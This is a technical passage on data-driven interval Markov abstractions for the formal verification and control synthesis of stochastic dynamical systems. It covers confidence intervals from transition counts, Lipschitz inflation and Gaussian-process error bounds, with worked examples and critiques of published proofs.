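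Rectangular cells cannot match a circular goal exactly, so the boundary cells have to count against the system. A cell counts as goal only if all of it lies in the goal, and as unsafe if any of it is unsafe. Badings proves that the model's probability is then still a lower bound, though a looser one than an exact match would give. Nazeri and colleagues use two labels for each property in their factored abstractions, one for cells where all states have the property and one for cells where none do. A boundary cell gets neither label, so being in it counts as neither reaching the goal nor avoiding danger.

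### What happens outside the partition

The abstraction never leaves its sink state, but the real system may return to the partitioned region. In the example, a system at 1.2 returns to [0, 1) at the next step with probability 0.673. The containment condition therefore fails at the sink, so the proof needs an intermediate process, used by Meng and Liu, that stops permanently when it first leaves the region. This stopped process is identical to the real system until the exit, and it satisfies a reach-avoid property only if it reaches the goal before leaving. A lower bound for the stopped process is therefore also a lower bound for the real system.

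Runs that leave the region, come back and then reach the goal count as failures in this model, so its best-case probability is not an upper bound for the real system. Getting an upper bound requires counting the sink as a success.

In a safety problem, the sink must carry the unsafe label if any state outside the region is unsafe. Badings gives an example in which four cells cover [−1, 1) and the real unsafe set is [0.4, 1.1), but only the cell [0.5, 1) has the unsafe label. The state 1.05 is unsafe but belongs to an unlabelled sink, so a run that entered the sink there would count as safe forever. The same error occurs inside the partition, because the states in [0.4, 0.5) are unsafe but lie in a cell without the unsafe label.

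### From an abstract strategy to a controller

In the version with actions, an abstract strategy is a table that gives an action for each cell and, if there is a deadline, for each time step. The controller measures the state x, finds its cell, looks up the action and applies the control input that a rule called an interface function gives for that action at x. For a task in stages, the controller also keeps track of the current stage. The containment condition now requires that, for every cell and action and each x in the cell, the input given by the interface function produces a distribution that the action's intervals allow.

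A probabilistic simulation relation combines these requirements. It pairs each continuous state with its cell and must meet three conditions: the initial states form a pair, paired states have the same labels, and for every pair and every abstract action, some input leads to matching distributions over next states. Two distributions match if one can draw from both jointly so that the results always form a pair. For instance, if each number is paired with its absolute value, the uniform distribution on [−1, 1] matches the uniform distribution on [0, 1], because one can draw x from the first and use |x| as the draw from the second. With cells, one draws the next continuous state and takes the cell containing it as the second draw.

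Badings and Abate extend the relation to systems with an unknown disturbance that follows no probability distribution, such as a drag coefficient known only to lie in a range. For every abstract action there must be an input such that, for every disturbance, the abstract adversary can choose a matching distribution. The input comes first in this condition because the controller has to pick it before knowing the disturbance, while the matching distribution may depend on the disturbance.

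In synthesis, the system must be able to carry out every abstract action, but the model need not include every possible input. Leaving out a good input lowers the guaranteed probability but doesn't make it wrong. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that pure safety verification usually needs a model that covers everything the system can do.

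Interface functions differ in how they use the exact state. Add an input to the example, so that x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + u(k) + w(k), and suppose the goal is to stay in [0, 1). The simplest kind of action applies one fixed input throughout the cell. With u = 0.25, the probability of staying ranges from 0.625 to 0.683. An action can instead aim at 0.5 by applying u = 0.5 − 0.5x. The next state is then 0.5 + w, so the probability is 0.683 throughout the cell. The thesis by Badings constructs abstractions of linear systems this way, and *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) notes that merging the states of a cell then loses no information about the system's probabilistic behaviour.

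Such an action is valid only if every state in the cell has an input that achieves it. If u must lie between −0.2 and 0.2, a system at 0 can aim no higher than 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.601. A model that still included the action "aim at 0.5" would give a probability of 0.683, which the system cannot achieve from 0. Nazeri and colleagues avoid this problem in nonlinear systems by aiming at a small region instead of a point. They allow the action only in cells where every state can reach the region before noise is added, and they take the minimum and maximum transition probabilities over the region. In the example, every state in [0, 1) can aim somewhere in [0.2, 0.3], which gives the interval [0.601, 0.645].

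Once containment holds for every cell and action, the imitation argument works for any strategy, so a designer can search the model for the best one without a new proof. Badings and Abate did this for a simulated vehicle with four state variables (two position coordinates, heading and speed), using 320,000 cells and 49 actions. The guaranteed probability of reaching the goal safely was 0.996 when the steering and drag coefficients were known, and 0.995 when each was known only to lie in [0.8, 0.9]. In both cases, all 10,000 simulated runs at the true value of 0.85 succeeded, which is consistent with the bounds. Widening both ranges to [0.7, 1.0] made the abstraction too conservative to give a useful bound.

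## Learning the intervals by counting transitions

An abstraction is correct if each interval contains the true transition probability from every state in the starting cell. Without the system's equations, the intervals must be estimated from recorded transitions. For a finite chain, it is enough to turn transition counts into bounds on probabilities. A continuous system needs a further argument, because a cell contains infinitely many states and the data cover only some of them.

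### Counting in a finite chain

Suppose an observer can always see which of its four states the delivery robot is in. The observer records 1,000 moves from "far", and 800 of them end near the dock. The obvious estimate of the transition probability is 0.8, but another 1,000 moves would give a slightly different number.

For a single successor, each move is like a coin toss that either reaches it or does not. Let n be the number of moves, k the number that reach the successor, and δ the acceptable probability of a wrong interval. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages of independent quantities, gives the interval

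k/n ± √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

cut off at 0 and 1. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution of the count directly. Its ends p_low and p_up solve

Σ C(n, j) · p_low^j · (1 − p_low)^(n−j) = δ/2, summed over j from k to n,

Σ C(n, j) · p_up^j · (1 − p_up)^(n−j) = δ/2, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j moves out of n. If k = 0 the lower end is 0, and if k = n the upper end is 1. The lower end exceeds the true probability only when the count is so high that a count at least that high had a probability below δ/2. The same reasoning applies to the upper end, so the interval is wrong with probability at most δ.

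| Successes in 1,000 moves | Hoeffding, δ = 0.01 | Clopper–Pearson, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 to 0.101 | 0.034 to 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.449 to 0.551 | 0.459 to 0.541 |
| 800 | 0.749 to 0.851 | 0.765 to 0.832 |

For a fixed number of samples, Hoeffding's interval has the same width whatever the transition count (before it is cut off at 0 and 1), because it allows for the most variable case, a probability of one half. Clopper–Pearson intervals get narrower as the observed frequency approaches 0 or 1. This helps with abstractions, where most cells are unlikely successors of any given cell.

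The guarantee requires the intervals for all of the chain's transitions to be correct at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities. If the total permitted error probability is β and there are N intervals, each interval can therefore be given an error probability of δ = β/N. The bound doesn't require the intervals to be independent, and they aren't, because a robot that reaches "near" more often than expected must fall less often than expected. Dividing β this way widens the intervals only modestly, since δ enters Hoeffding's formula through the square root of a logarithm. With β = 0.01 and 160,000 intervals, one for each pair of 400 cells, each interval is about 1.8 times as wide as it would be with δ = β.

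*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presents a verification algorithm based on transition counts. Besides simulated runs, it needs only a positive lower bound p_min on the non-zero transition probabilities. Each action then has at most 1/p_min successors, so with A state-action pairs, the algorithm can allow each transition an error probability of δ · p_min / A and keep the total within δ. It computes Hoeffding lower bounds for the observed transitions and leaves the remaining probability unassigned. It treats this remainder as failure when computing the lower bound on the probability of success, and as success when computing the upper bound.

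In their example, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability, and five samples happen to reach the goal once and the dead end four times. With an error probability of 0.1 per transition, the margin is 0.48, so the dead end has probability at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32 and the goal has probability at most 0.68. After 500 samples, the margin is below 0.05. An earlier algorithm would have needed more than a billion steps on the same example before its first update.

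Ashok and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and property for 30 minutes each. Given only p_min, the algorithm brought the gap between its upper and lower bounds below 0.1 in six cases and learned nothing in five. When it was also given the number of successors of each action, the gap was below 0.1 in all 16.

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, examined how much of the data this kind of algorithm wastes. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Clopper–Pearson intervals cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.44. Using knowledge of the model reduced it more. For instance, if an action has exactly two successors, the interval for one probability determines the interval for the other, because the probabilities add up to 1. Combining several such techniques with the better intervals reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.75 on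 average. Also ignoring transitions that cannot affect the property in question raised the average factor to about 90, with one case above 1,500.

An abstraction learned from data can use few of these larger savings, because nobody knows in advance which cells can follow which. It can still use the better intervals. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that the interval formula in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* was a weaker version of Clopper–Pearson. Nazeri and colleagues then adopted Clopper–Pearson in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis*, where they sample the noise separately from the dynamics.

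### From sampled states to a whole cell

In the earlier example, x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + w(k), where w is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. If 10,000 samples all start from 0.5, the centre of the cell [0, 1), each has a probability of 0.625 of landing back in the cell, so about 6,250 successors land there. With δ = 10⁻⁶, Hoeffding's interval is about [0.598, 0.652]. This is a good interval for the state 0.5, but across the cell the true probability ranges from 0.477 to 0.683, and the interval misses both ends.

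In August 2025, Nazeri and colleagues solved this problem for data that contain only transitions. Fix a starting cell s and, if the system has inputs, one input ū to apply there. Let (x₁, x₁⁺), …, (x_M, x_M⁺) be the samples that start in s. The method replaces each observed successor x_i⁺ by the set B_i of all points within a distance

r_i = L_X · (the largest distance from x_i to any state in s).

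If a sample used a slightly different input u_i, the distance grows by L_U · ‖u_i − ū‖. For each possible next cell s′, the method then makes two counts:

M_low = the number of sets B_i that lie entirely inside s′,

M_up = the number of sets B_i that touch s′.

The Clopper–Pearson formulas turn the smaller count into the lower end of the interval and the larger count into the upper end. With an error β′ for the interval, this gives

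P_low(s, s′) = Beta⁻¹(β′/2; M_low, M − M_low + 1),

P_up(s, s′) = Beta⁻¹(1 − β′/2; M_up + 1, M − M_up).

Here Beta⁻¹(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. Beta quantiles are a standard way to write the solutions of the two binomial equations. The exceptions at zero and M are the same as before.

### Why the intervals cover every state in the cell

The proof uses the same noise value η_i that produced x_i⁺ but a different starting state. If the system had started at another state x in s, it would have landed at most L_X · ‖x − x_i‖ away from x_i⁺, and therefore in B_i. Each recorded transition thus bounds the successors of every state in the cell under that noise value.

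Write F(η) for the set of all successors of s under the noise value η. If F(η) lies inside s′, the successor of each x does too, and if the successor of some x is in s′, then F(η) touches s′. It follows that, for every x in s,

Pr(F(η) lies inside s′) ≤ T(s′ | x) ≤ Pr(F(η) touches s′).

The sets F(η_i) are unobservable, but whether each one lies inside s′ depends only on the noise, so the number that do is a binomial count. A Clopper–Pearson lower bound computed from this hidden count would be valid. Since B_i contains F(η_i), the observed count M_low is at most the hidden count, so it gives a lower bound that is no larger and therefore still valid. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that the upper bound is valid.

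The two outer probabilities do not depend on x, so a single confidence statement covers all the states in the cell. This avoids dividing β among the states, which would not work because there are infinitely many of them. By a union bound over the cells and inputs, the whole abstraction is then correct with probability at least 1 − β.

The hidden counts are binomial, with the outer probabilities in the inequality above as their success probabilities. The original proof mistakenly uses the true minimum and maximum of T(s′ | x) instead. The error is harmless because the outer probabilities bracket the true range, and the 2026 paper on factored abstractions by Nazeri and colleagues gives the correct argument.

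Badings and colleagues also check that the intervals in each row allow at least one probability distribution, as the definition of an interval Markov chain requires. If all M samples are replayed from any one state x in the cell, the fractions of successors that land in each cell add up to 1. Each fraction lies between M_low/M and M_up/M, and the learned interval contains that whole range, so the fractions form a distribution that the intervals allow.

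### The example with learned intervals

In the example, L_X is 0.5 and the farthest states are 0.5 away from the centre, so each successor from the centre becomes an interval that extends 0.25 to either side. This interval fits inside [0, 1) if the successor is between 0.25 and 0.75, which has probability 0.341. It touches [0, 1) if the successor is between −0.25 and 1.25, which has probability 0.819. With unlimited data, the learned probability interval would approach [0.341, 0.819], which is wider than the true range of [0.477, 0.683].

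The difference here comes from considering all the states in the cell at once, not from inflation. The successor of the centre is 0.25 + w, so the inflated interval runs from w to w + 0.5, which is exactly the set of successors of the cell under that noise. A system at 0 stays in the cell if w is between 0 and 1, and a system just below 1 stays if w is between −0.5 and 0.5. The lower count includes only noise values that keep both systems in the cell, those between 0 and 0.5. The upper count includes any value that keeps at least one state in the cell, so its range is −0.5 to 1.

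With 10,000 samples, typical counts are 3,413 and 8,186. For an error probability of 10⁻⁶, Hoeffding's inequality gives about [0.314, 0.846] and Clopper–Pearson about [0.318, 0.837]. The finite sample therefore widens the interval much less than the requirement to cover the whole cell does. The guaranteed probability of staying in the cell for two steps is 0.318² ≈ 0.10, compared with 0.228 for the abstraction built from the known equations.

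The starting points of the samples also affect the interval. A sample that starts at the edge of the cell can be up to 1 away from other states in the cell, so it needs an inflation of 0.5, twice as much as one that starts at the centre. If the starting points are spread evenly over the cell, the interval approaches [0.171, 0.868] as the number of samples grows. In the DARSY experiments, Badings and colleagues start every sample at the centre of its cell, which they can do because their simulator can start from any state.

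In a one-dimensional grid of equal cells, an inflated successor is at least L_X times as wide as a cell. If L_X is 1 or more, the successor never fits inside a single cell, so every lower bound is zero, no matter how fine the grid or how large the dataset. Bahmani and colleagues also attribute the zeros in learned intervals to inflation. One remedy is to subdivide the starting cell when computing the intervals.

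An abstraction full of zero lower bounds can still be useful. In DARSY's pendulum benchmark, cells are about 0.031 radians wide, and the supplied Lipschitz constants turn each successor from a cell's centre into a box about 0.044 radians wide, so no box fits inside a cell. With 100,000 samples for each cell and input, the tool still guarantees success with probability 0.992 for one version of the pendulum. It can do so because the upper bounds limit the probability that the system lands outside the group of cells that the boxes touch. If success is likely from every cell in that group, it matters little which one the system enters.

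### How many intervals share the error

The union bound has to cover every interval that could have influenced the result. In an August 2025 car-parking experiment, Nazeri and colleagues allowed each interval an error probability of 0.05/10,000. The finished abstraction had 8,199 transitions, so they concluded that all its intervals were correct with probability at least 0.95.

That count seems too low. The method divided each of 144 cells into nine parts, computed intervals for the available inputs in each part, and kept the input that looked best for each action. Choosing the best of many estimates tends to select ones that look good by chance, so the error probability of 0.05 must also cover the rejected candidates. With 121 inputs and 145 possible successors, there are roughly 23 million candidate intervals. Dividing 0.05 among all of them would repair the guarantee and, by Hoeffding's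 formula, widen the statistical margins by only about a quarter.

DARSY avoids the problem by treating every input as a separate action and dividing β by the total number of intervals in the abstraction. The pendulum abstraction has about five million intervals, so with β = 0.001 each interval has an error probability of about 2 · 10⁻¹⁰. Correct intervals give valid bounds for every strategy, so the designer can use the same data to search for the best strategy, as Nazeri and colleagues point out in the factored paper.

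### Which data the proof allows

The counts are binomial only if the noise in each sample is drawn from the same distribution, independently of the other samples and of the state and input from which the sample starts. Ordinary data collection can easily violate this. If a simulator resets its random number generator to the same seed before each sample, all 10,000 samples contain the same noise value. A drone that records 100 transitions per second collects 10,000 in under two minutes, perhaps all during the same gust. If the logger loses the last transition before each crash, the dataset lacks the noise values that matter most for safety.

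Nazeri and colleagues suggest that data can also come from a system running under a controller. Using a controller is not a problem, since it picks each input before the noise occurs. Long runs are harder to justify because each successor is the next starting state, so the number of visits to a cell depends on earlier noise. The proof for the factored method fixes the starting states and inputs first and treats the noise as independent of them, which is not true within a single run. Separate samples from each cell, as in DARSY, satisfy this independence assumption.

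The number of samples must not depend on the outcomes either. Suppose that the delivery robot's observer stops recording at the first fall from "far". The true probability of a fall is 0.2, but the fraction of falls in the record averages 0.40, because an early fall ends the record and leaves a high fraction. Adding data until the guarantee looks good enough creates a similar bias. Ashok and colleagues allow for repeated calculations by giving the first an error probability of δ/2, the second δ/4, and so on, so the total never exceeds δ.

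Finally, the noise and the dynamics must be the same in use as during data collection. If the example system acquires a steady drift of −0.5 per step after the samples were taken, the probability of staying in the cell from state 0 falls from 0.477 to 0.157, below the learned lower bound of 0.318. Smaller changes may be harmless. If instead the standard deviation of the noise doubles to 1, the probability of staying is between 0.341 and 0.383, still inside the learned interval. The guarantee still holds under any change that keeps every transition probability within its interval, because the adversary may choose a new distribution at each step.

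### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

The confidence level accounts only for the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample. A wrong Lipschitz constant can still invalidate the result, as the example shows when the user supplies various values for a constant whose true value is 0.5.

| Constant supplied | Inflation to either side | Interval with unlimited data | Contains the true range [0.477, 0.683]? |
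|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.493 to 0.733 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.341 to 0.819 | yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.927 | yes |

With the constant 0.25 and 10,000 samples, Hoeffding's lower bound is about 0.466, which is still correct only because the statistical margin is wide enough to cover the mistake. With a million samples, the bound rises to 0.490 and is wrong, so collecting more data makes the result worse. Overstating the constant keeps the bounds valid but loosens them, and doubling it in this example leaves no useful lower bound.

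The constant must also hold for every noise value, so an average is not enough. If the rule is x(k+1) = η(k)·x(k) and η is usually near 0.5 but occasionally reaches 1.5, then L_X is 1.5. If η is normally distributed, no finite L_X exists. The car-parking experiment has no finite L_U because unbounded Gaussian noise multiplies the effect of the steering angle. It can do without L_U only if the controller uses exactly the inputs at which the data were collected, since the term L_U · ‖u_i − ū‖ is then zero.

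Badings and colleagues list several ways to obtain a constant. An engineer may know one from experience, or may know the form of the equations and compute the worst case over their unknown parameters. Given a probability distribution over possible dynamics, statistical methods can give a constant that holds with a stated confidence. The chance that this constant is wrong then adds to β, and the result depends on the assumed distribution.

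Estimating the Lipschitz constant from transitions alone is harder. Without noise, one could compute the slope between each pair of samples (the distance between the successors divided by the distance between the starting states) and take the largest. This estimate never exceeds the true constant, but it is too low, and therefore unsafe, if the dynamics are steeper somewhere between the samples. With noise, two successors also differ because their noise values differ, so the slopes no longer measure f alone. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) includes an algorithm that estimates a Lipschitz constant from sampled trajectories, but states that an abstraction built directly from the estimate would have no formal guarantee.

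Nazeri and colleagues refer readers who have only observations to *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) and *Formal Verification of Unknown Stochastic Systems via Non-parametric Estimation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024). According to Nazeri and colleagues, such methods work under additional smoothness assumptions.

Zhang and colleagues first estimate the probability density of the next state given the current one, by placing a small bell curve on each observed transition. They then find the steepest slope of this density with respect to the current state and average the result over repeated datasets. The error bound requires known limits on the density's third derivatives, and it applies only to the average of the estimate as the number of samples n goes to infinity. The error shrinks at the same slow rate as in the 2026 paper by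 Zhang and Soudjani. For a finite dataset, the method gives no probability that the estimated constant is large enough, so there is nothing to add to β.

The constants also don't match. Zhang and colleagues estimate how fast the density changes, but the inflation step depends on how far apart two successors can be under the same noise. In the example, this second constant is 0.5 whatever the amount of noise. The density's constant is about 0.48 when the noise has standard deviation 0.5, but about 48 when it has standard deviation 0.05. Substituting one for the other could make the intervals useless or wrong.

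Transitions cannot even determine the Lipschitz constant of f. Suppose the rule in the example were instead 0.5·x + w for x below 0.5 and 0.5·x − w for x from 0.5 upwards. The transition probabilities would stay the same, because w and −w have the same distribution, so the two rules would be indistinguishable in any dataset of transitions. But the new rule has no Lipschitz constant, because under the same noise w = 0.4, two neighbouring states on either side of 0.5 land about 0.8 apart.

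This does not invalidate the intervals. They bound transition probabilities, so the constant 0.5 is sufficient for both rules. The proof requires only that some rule with the stated constant produces the system's transition probabilities. But that is still an assumption about unsampled states, and the DARSY benchmarks do not test how well a user could justify it. For example, the pendulum's constants match the slopes of its equations, which the tool's developers knew.

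## Learning the intervals through a model of the dynamics or the noise

Counting estimates each cell's intervals only from transitions that start in that cell, even though the system probably behaves similarly in neighbouring cells. Learning a model of the dynamics, or of the noise when the dynamics are already known, lets the same data inform the intervals of many cells.

### Gaussian process regression

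Suppose for now that the unknown function f returns a single number. (For a system with n state variables, the method fits n such functions.) The data are m pairs (x_i, y_i) with y_i = f(x_i) + v_i, where v_i is noise. Gaussian process regression starts from a kernel κ(x, x′), which expresses how strongly the value of f at x should resemble its value at x′. The usual choice is the squared exponential kernel,

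κ(x, x′) = exp( −‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²) ),

sometimes multiplied by a constant. The length scale ℓ sets the distance over which f can change noticeably.

Let K be the m × m matrix of the values κ(x_i, x_j), k(x) the column of the values κ(x, x_i), y the column of measurements, and λ an assumed noise variance. The posterior mean and variance are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = κ(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x).

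The mean is the estimate of f(x), and σ(x) measures the estimate's uncertainty. For example, if ℓ = 1, λ = 0.25 and the only measurement is y = 1 at x = 0, then the estimate at x = 0 is 0.8, with σ = 0.45. At x = 1 the estimate is 0.49, with σ = 0.84. At x = 3 the measurement has almost no influence, so the estimate is close to 0 and σ is close to 1.

Jackson and colleagues use the two formulas only to fit a curve, and take their guarantee from a separate theorem. If f were a random draw from a Gaussian distribution over functions with this kernel, and the noise were normal with variance λ, then f(x) would be normally distributed with the mean and variance that the formulas give. But a drone's dynamics are not a random draw, and its noise need not be normal.

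### The error bound

The theorem depends on how complicated f is, as measured by its norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions associated with the kernel κ. This space contains all weighted sums Σ α_i κ(x, z_i) and their limits, and the squared norm of such a sum is ΣΣ α_i α_j κ(z_i, z_j). A function has a large norm if it takes large values or varies quickly relative to ℓ.

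Assume that the norm of f is at most B and that the noise is R-sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017) that, with λ = 1 + 2/m and with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise in the data,

|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ b(δ) · σ(x) for every x at once,

b(δ) = B + R · √( 2(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ).

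Here Γ is an upper bound on the information gain, a measure of how much m measurements could reveal about f.

Jackson and colleagues, and later papers that build on theirs, print b(δ) multiplied by an extra factor of R/√λ. That version cannot be right, because R could be zero without noise, and the error bound would then be zero everywhere, which would mean that a few measurements determine f completely. With R = 0.01, close to the noise level in their experiments, the factor makes the bound about a hundred times too small. If their software used the printed formula, the intervals in the experiments below are narrower than the theorem justifies.

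*Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* uses Γ = m · ln(1 + 1/λ) as its bound on the information gain for a kernel with maximum value 1. This Γ grows in proportion to m, while σ(x) cannot shrink faster than about 1/√m, so the correct form of the error bound never falls below about 1.2R, however much data is collected. Tighter values of Γ are available for some kernels, including the squared exponential.

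### From the error bound to transition intervals

To bound the probability of a transition from a cell s to a cell s′, Jackson and colleagues compute the image of s (the set of all μ(x) for x in s) and compare it with s′. There are three cases.

- If the image lies inside s′ with a margin ε on every side, the system can miss s′ only if the fit is wrong by more than ε. The interval is [p, 1], where p is the probability that the error is at most ε throughout s.
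- If the image lies outside s′ by at least ε, the interval is [0, 1 − p].
- If the image overlaps the boundary of s′, the interval is [0, 1].

For example, suppose the posterior mean maps the cell [0, 1) onto [0.25, 0.75] and s′ is the same cell, so the margin is 0.25. Let σ(x) be at most 0.05 in the cell, with B = 2, R = 0.5 and Γ = 10. The multiplier b(δ) can then be as large as 0.25/0.05 = 5, which corresponds to δ ≈ 0.0009, so the interval is [0.9991, 1]. If σ(x) reaches 0.06, the multiplier can be at most 4.17. But b(δ) is above 4.3 for every δ, so the theorem gives no bound and the interval becomes [0, 1].

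In both the 2020 paper and the 2022 article, the dynamics are deterministic and only the measurements are noisy. The true probability of reaching s′ from a given state and action is therefore either 0 or 1, so a lower bound of 0.9991 reflects confidence in the fit rather than randomness in the system. The 2022 abstraction cannot produce a controller, because a controller would see only noisy measurements and could not be certain which cell the system is in. Verification is still possible because the bounds cover every strategy.

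The 2020 experiments used 1,000 training points on the square [−4, 4] × [−4, 4], divided into 1,024 cells with sides of 0.25. Jackson and colleagues set ε = 0.12 by hand, which is close to the largest useful value because a margin of 0.125 on each side would eliminate the target cell. For a system that could switch between two linear rules at every step, they identified starting cells from which it would stay in the square for 1,000 steps under any switching strategy. When they reduced ε for another linear system, the two-step lower bounds fell to zero almost everywhere.

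The method in the 2022 article automatically chooses the best margin for each pair of cells, then sorts the starting cells into "yes", "no" and undecided ones, as Lahijanian and colleagues did for known dynamics. For a linear system, the undecided region shrank towards the result for known dynamics as the dataset grew from 100 to 500 to 2,000 points, though more slowly towards the end.

The computation took 91.2 hours for a two-dimensional nonlinear system with 2,000 data points and 16,384 cells, or about 20 seconds per cell. An earlier test with 200 points and 1,601 states took about 0.3 seconds per state. Most of the time went into bounding μ and σ over each cell, a search whose running time grows with the square of the number of data points. Checking the finished model of 1,601 states took less than a quarter of a second.

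Schön, Naseer and colleagues (2024) avoid much of this search in *Data-driven abstractions via binary-tree Gaussian processes for formal verification*. Their kernel makes the posterior mean and variance constant on each piece of a partition, so the pieces can serve as cells.

### Adding noise to the dynamics

Jiang, Zhao and Coogan (2022), in *Safe Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Planning via Interval MDP Abstraction*, consider a system that is random at every step:

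x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + u(k) + g(x(k)) + w(k).

The user knows f and the distribution of the noise w, which must be symmetric and single-peaked in each coordinate. Only g is unknown, and a Gaussian process estimates it. The controller chooses u to cancel f and the estimate of g and to steer the state towards the centre of a target cell. The state misses the centre by the estimation error, which is at most γ, plus the noise.

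If the target is [0, 1), the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the expected next state lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The probability of hitting the target is highest, at 0.683, when the expected state is 0.5, and lowest, at 0.645, when it is 0.3 or 0.7, so the interval is [0.645, 0.683]. Both endpoints are transition probabilities, and the confidence in the fit applies to the interval as a whole.

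The same paper gives a method for collecting data safely. The method finds a set of cells in which the robot can keep moving with no chance of entering a dangerous cell, gathers 250 samples there, refits g, and repeats. As the estimate of g improves, the safe set grows towards the goal. In a simulation with 25 cells, where g represented the unknown slope of the terrain, the method took 15 rounds on average to find a strategy with a computed success probability of 1.

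That result is weaker than the theory behind it. Jiang and colleagues give a formula for the multiplier b(δ) but set it to 2 in the simulation. They estimate the largest error in each cell from 100 sampled points, and use a faster approximate regression without bounding the error it adds. They also generated the true g from the same kernel and length scale that the robot used for learning, so the simulation could not show the effect of a badly chosen kernel.

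### Tighter bounds for bounded noise

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, assume that the noise never exceeds a known limit. They split the error at x into the error the fit would have without noise, which they bound using the norm bound B, and a weighted sum of the noise values, which they bound using Hoeffding's inequality. This removes the information gain from the formula and lets the user choose λ freely.

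With 95% confidence and a squared exponential kernel, the average error bound for a two-dimensional linear system fell from 7.53 to 0.57, while the true error was 0.06. For a five-dimensional car model, the bound fell from 22.63 to 5.60, while the true error was 0.51. The paper describes the improvement as at least tenfold, but for the car it is only fourfold. The bounds were much smaller with a deep kernel, which passes states through a trained neural network before comparing them. With this kernel, the new bound for the car was 0.46 and the true error was 0.06.

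Reed and colleagues used their bounds to compute barrier certificates. The probabilistic bound does not transfer easily to interval models, because it holds with probability 1 − δ for each state separately, but an abstraction needs it to hold for all the states in a cell at once. If a bound has a 5% chance of failing at each of 20 states, and the failures are independent, it holds at all of them with a probability of only 36%. Zhang and Soudjani make a similar objection to using a bounded-noise method of this kind for interval models. Reed and colleagues also give a deterministic bound, which holds at every state with certainty and would avoid the problem, but it is looser, at 0.86 for the linear system and 10.33 for the car with the squared exponential kernel.

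### Can anyone check the kernel assumptions?

All these bounds depend on B, and no dataset can show that a value of B is large enough. The function f could have a narrow spike between samples that makes its norm arbitrarily large. Data can only show that a value is too small, which happens when every function that fits the measurements has a larger norm. The choice of B makes a great difference in practice. In the example with the interval [0.9991, 1], raising B from 2 to 2.5 lowers the guaranteed probability to about 0.78, and raising it to 3 gives the trivial interval [0, 1].

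Jackson and colleagues reply that the assumption is mild, because functions in the space of the squared exponential kernel can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This is true, but closer approximations may need ever larger norms. Every function in the space is also smooth, so none can exactly represent a motor that hits its torque limit or a ball that bounces.

The 2022 article computes B by dividing the largest value of |f| by the square root of the smallest value of the kernel over the region, and the user can bound the largest value of |f| with a Lipschitz constant. Reed and colleagues recommend the same formula, but it is incorrect. On the interval [−0.5, 0.5] with ℓ = 1, the function f(x) = κ(x, 0.5) − κ(x, −0.5) has norm √(2 − 2e^(−1/2)) ≈ 0.89. Its largest value is 0.39 and the square root of the smallest kernel value is 0.78, so the formula gives 0.51, which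 is less than the norm. The proof compares two matrices entry by entry, which is not enough to establish the inequality it needs. No formula based only on the largest value of |f| could work, because a function can oscillate ever faster without that value increasing, and its norm then grows without limit.

*Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes the typical practice of choosing the kernel's parameters, including the length scale ℓ, by maximising the likelihood of the data and then holding them fixed when computing the error bounds. The theorem assumes a kernel chosen in advance, so δ does not cover the risk that the fitted parameters are wrong. If the length scale is too long, the method understates the uncertainty. With one noise-free measurement at 0, the posterior standard deviation at 1 is 0.80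 for ℓ = 1 but only 0.32 for ℓ = 3. In a November 2026 paper, Nazeri and colleagues still call obtaining valid bounds with unknown kernel parameters a significant challenge.

Counting also rests on a constant that data cannot confirm, but the kernel assumption is stronger. A function with norm at most B under the squared exponential kernel has a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ, whereas many functions with a small Lipschitz constant, such as |x|, are not in the kernel's function space. An engineer can also often judge how fast a drone's next position changes with its current one, while a kernel norm has no such physical meaning.

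In return, the stronger assumption greatly reduces the amount of data needed. The experiments by Jackson and colleagues used 1,000 or 2,000 measurements for a whole region, whereas DARSY's pendulum benchmark used 100,000 for each cell and input. The true errors were also far smaller than the bounds of Reed and colleagues, which suggests that a moderately wrong B would often do no harm, but those tests used systems whose equations the researchers knew.

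### Known dynamics and unknown noise

If the user knows f and the noise is additive, they can compute the noise value of each observed transition as w = x⁺ − f(x, u) and use the same values for every cell. In the earlier example, where the controller aims at 0.5 from every state in [0, 1), 10,000 noise samples and an error probability of 10⁻⁶ give a Clopper–Pearson interval of about [0.66, 0.71] for the probability of staying in the cell.

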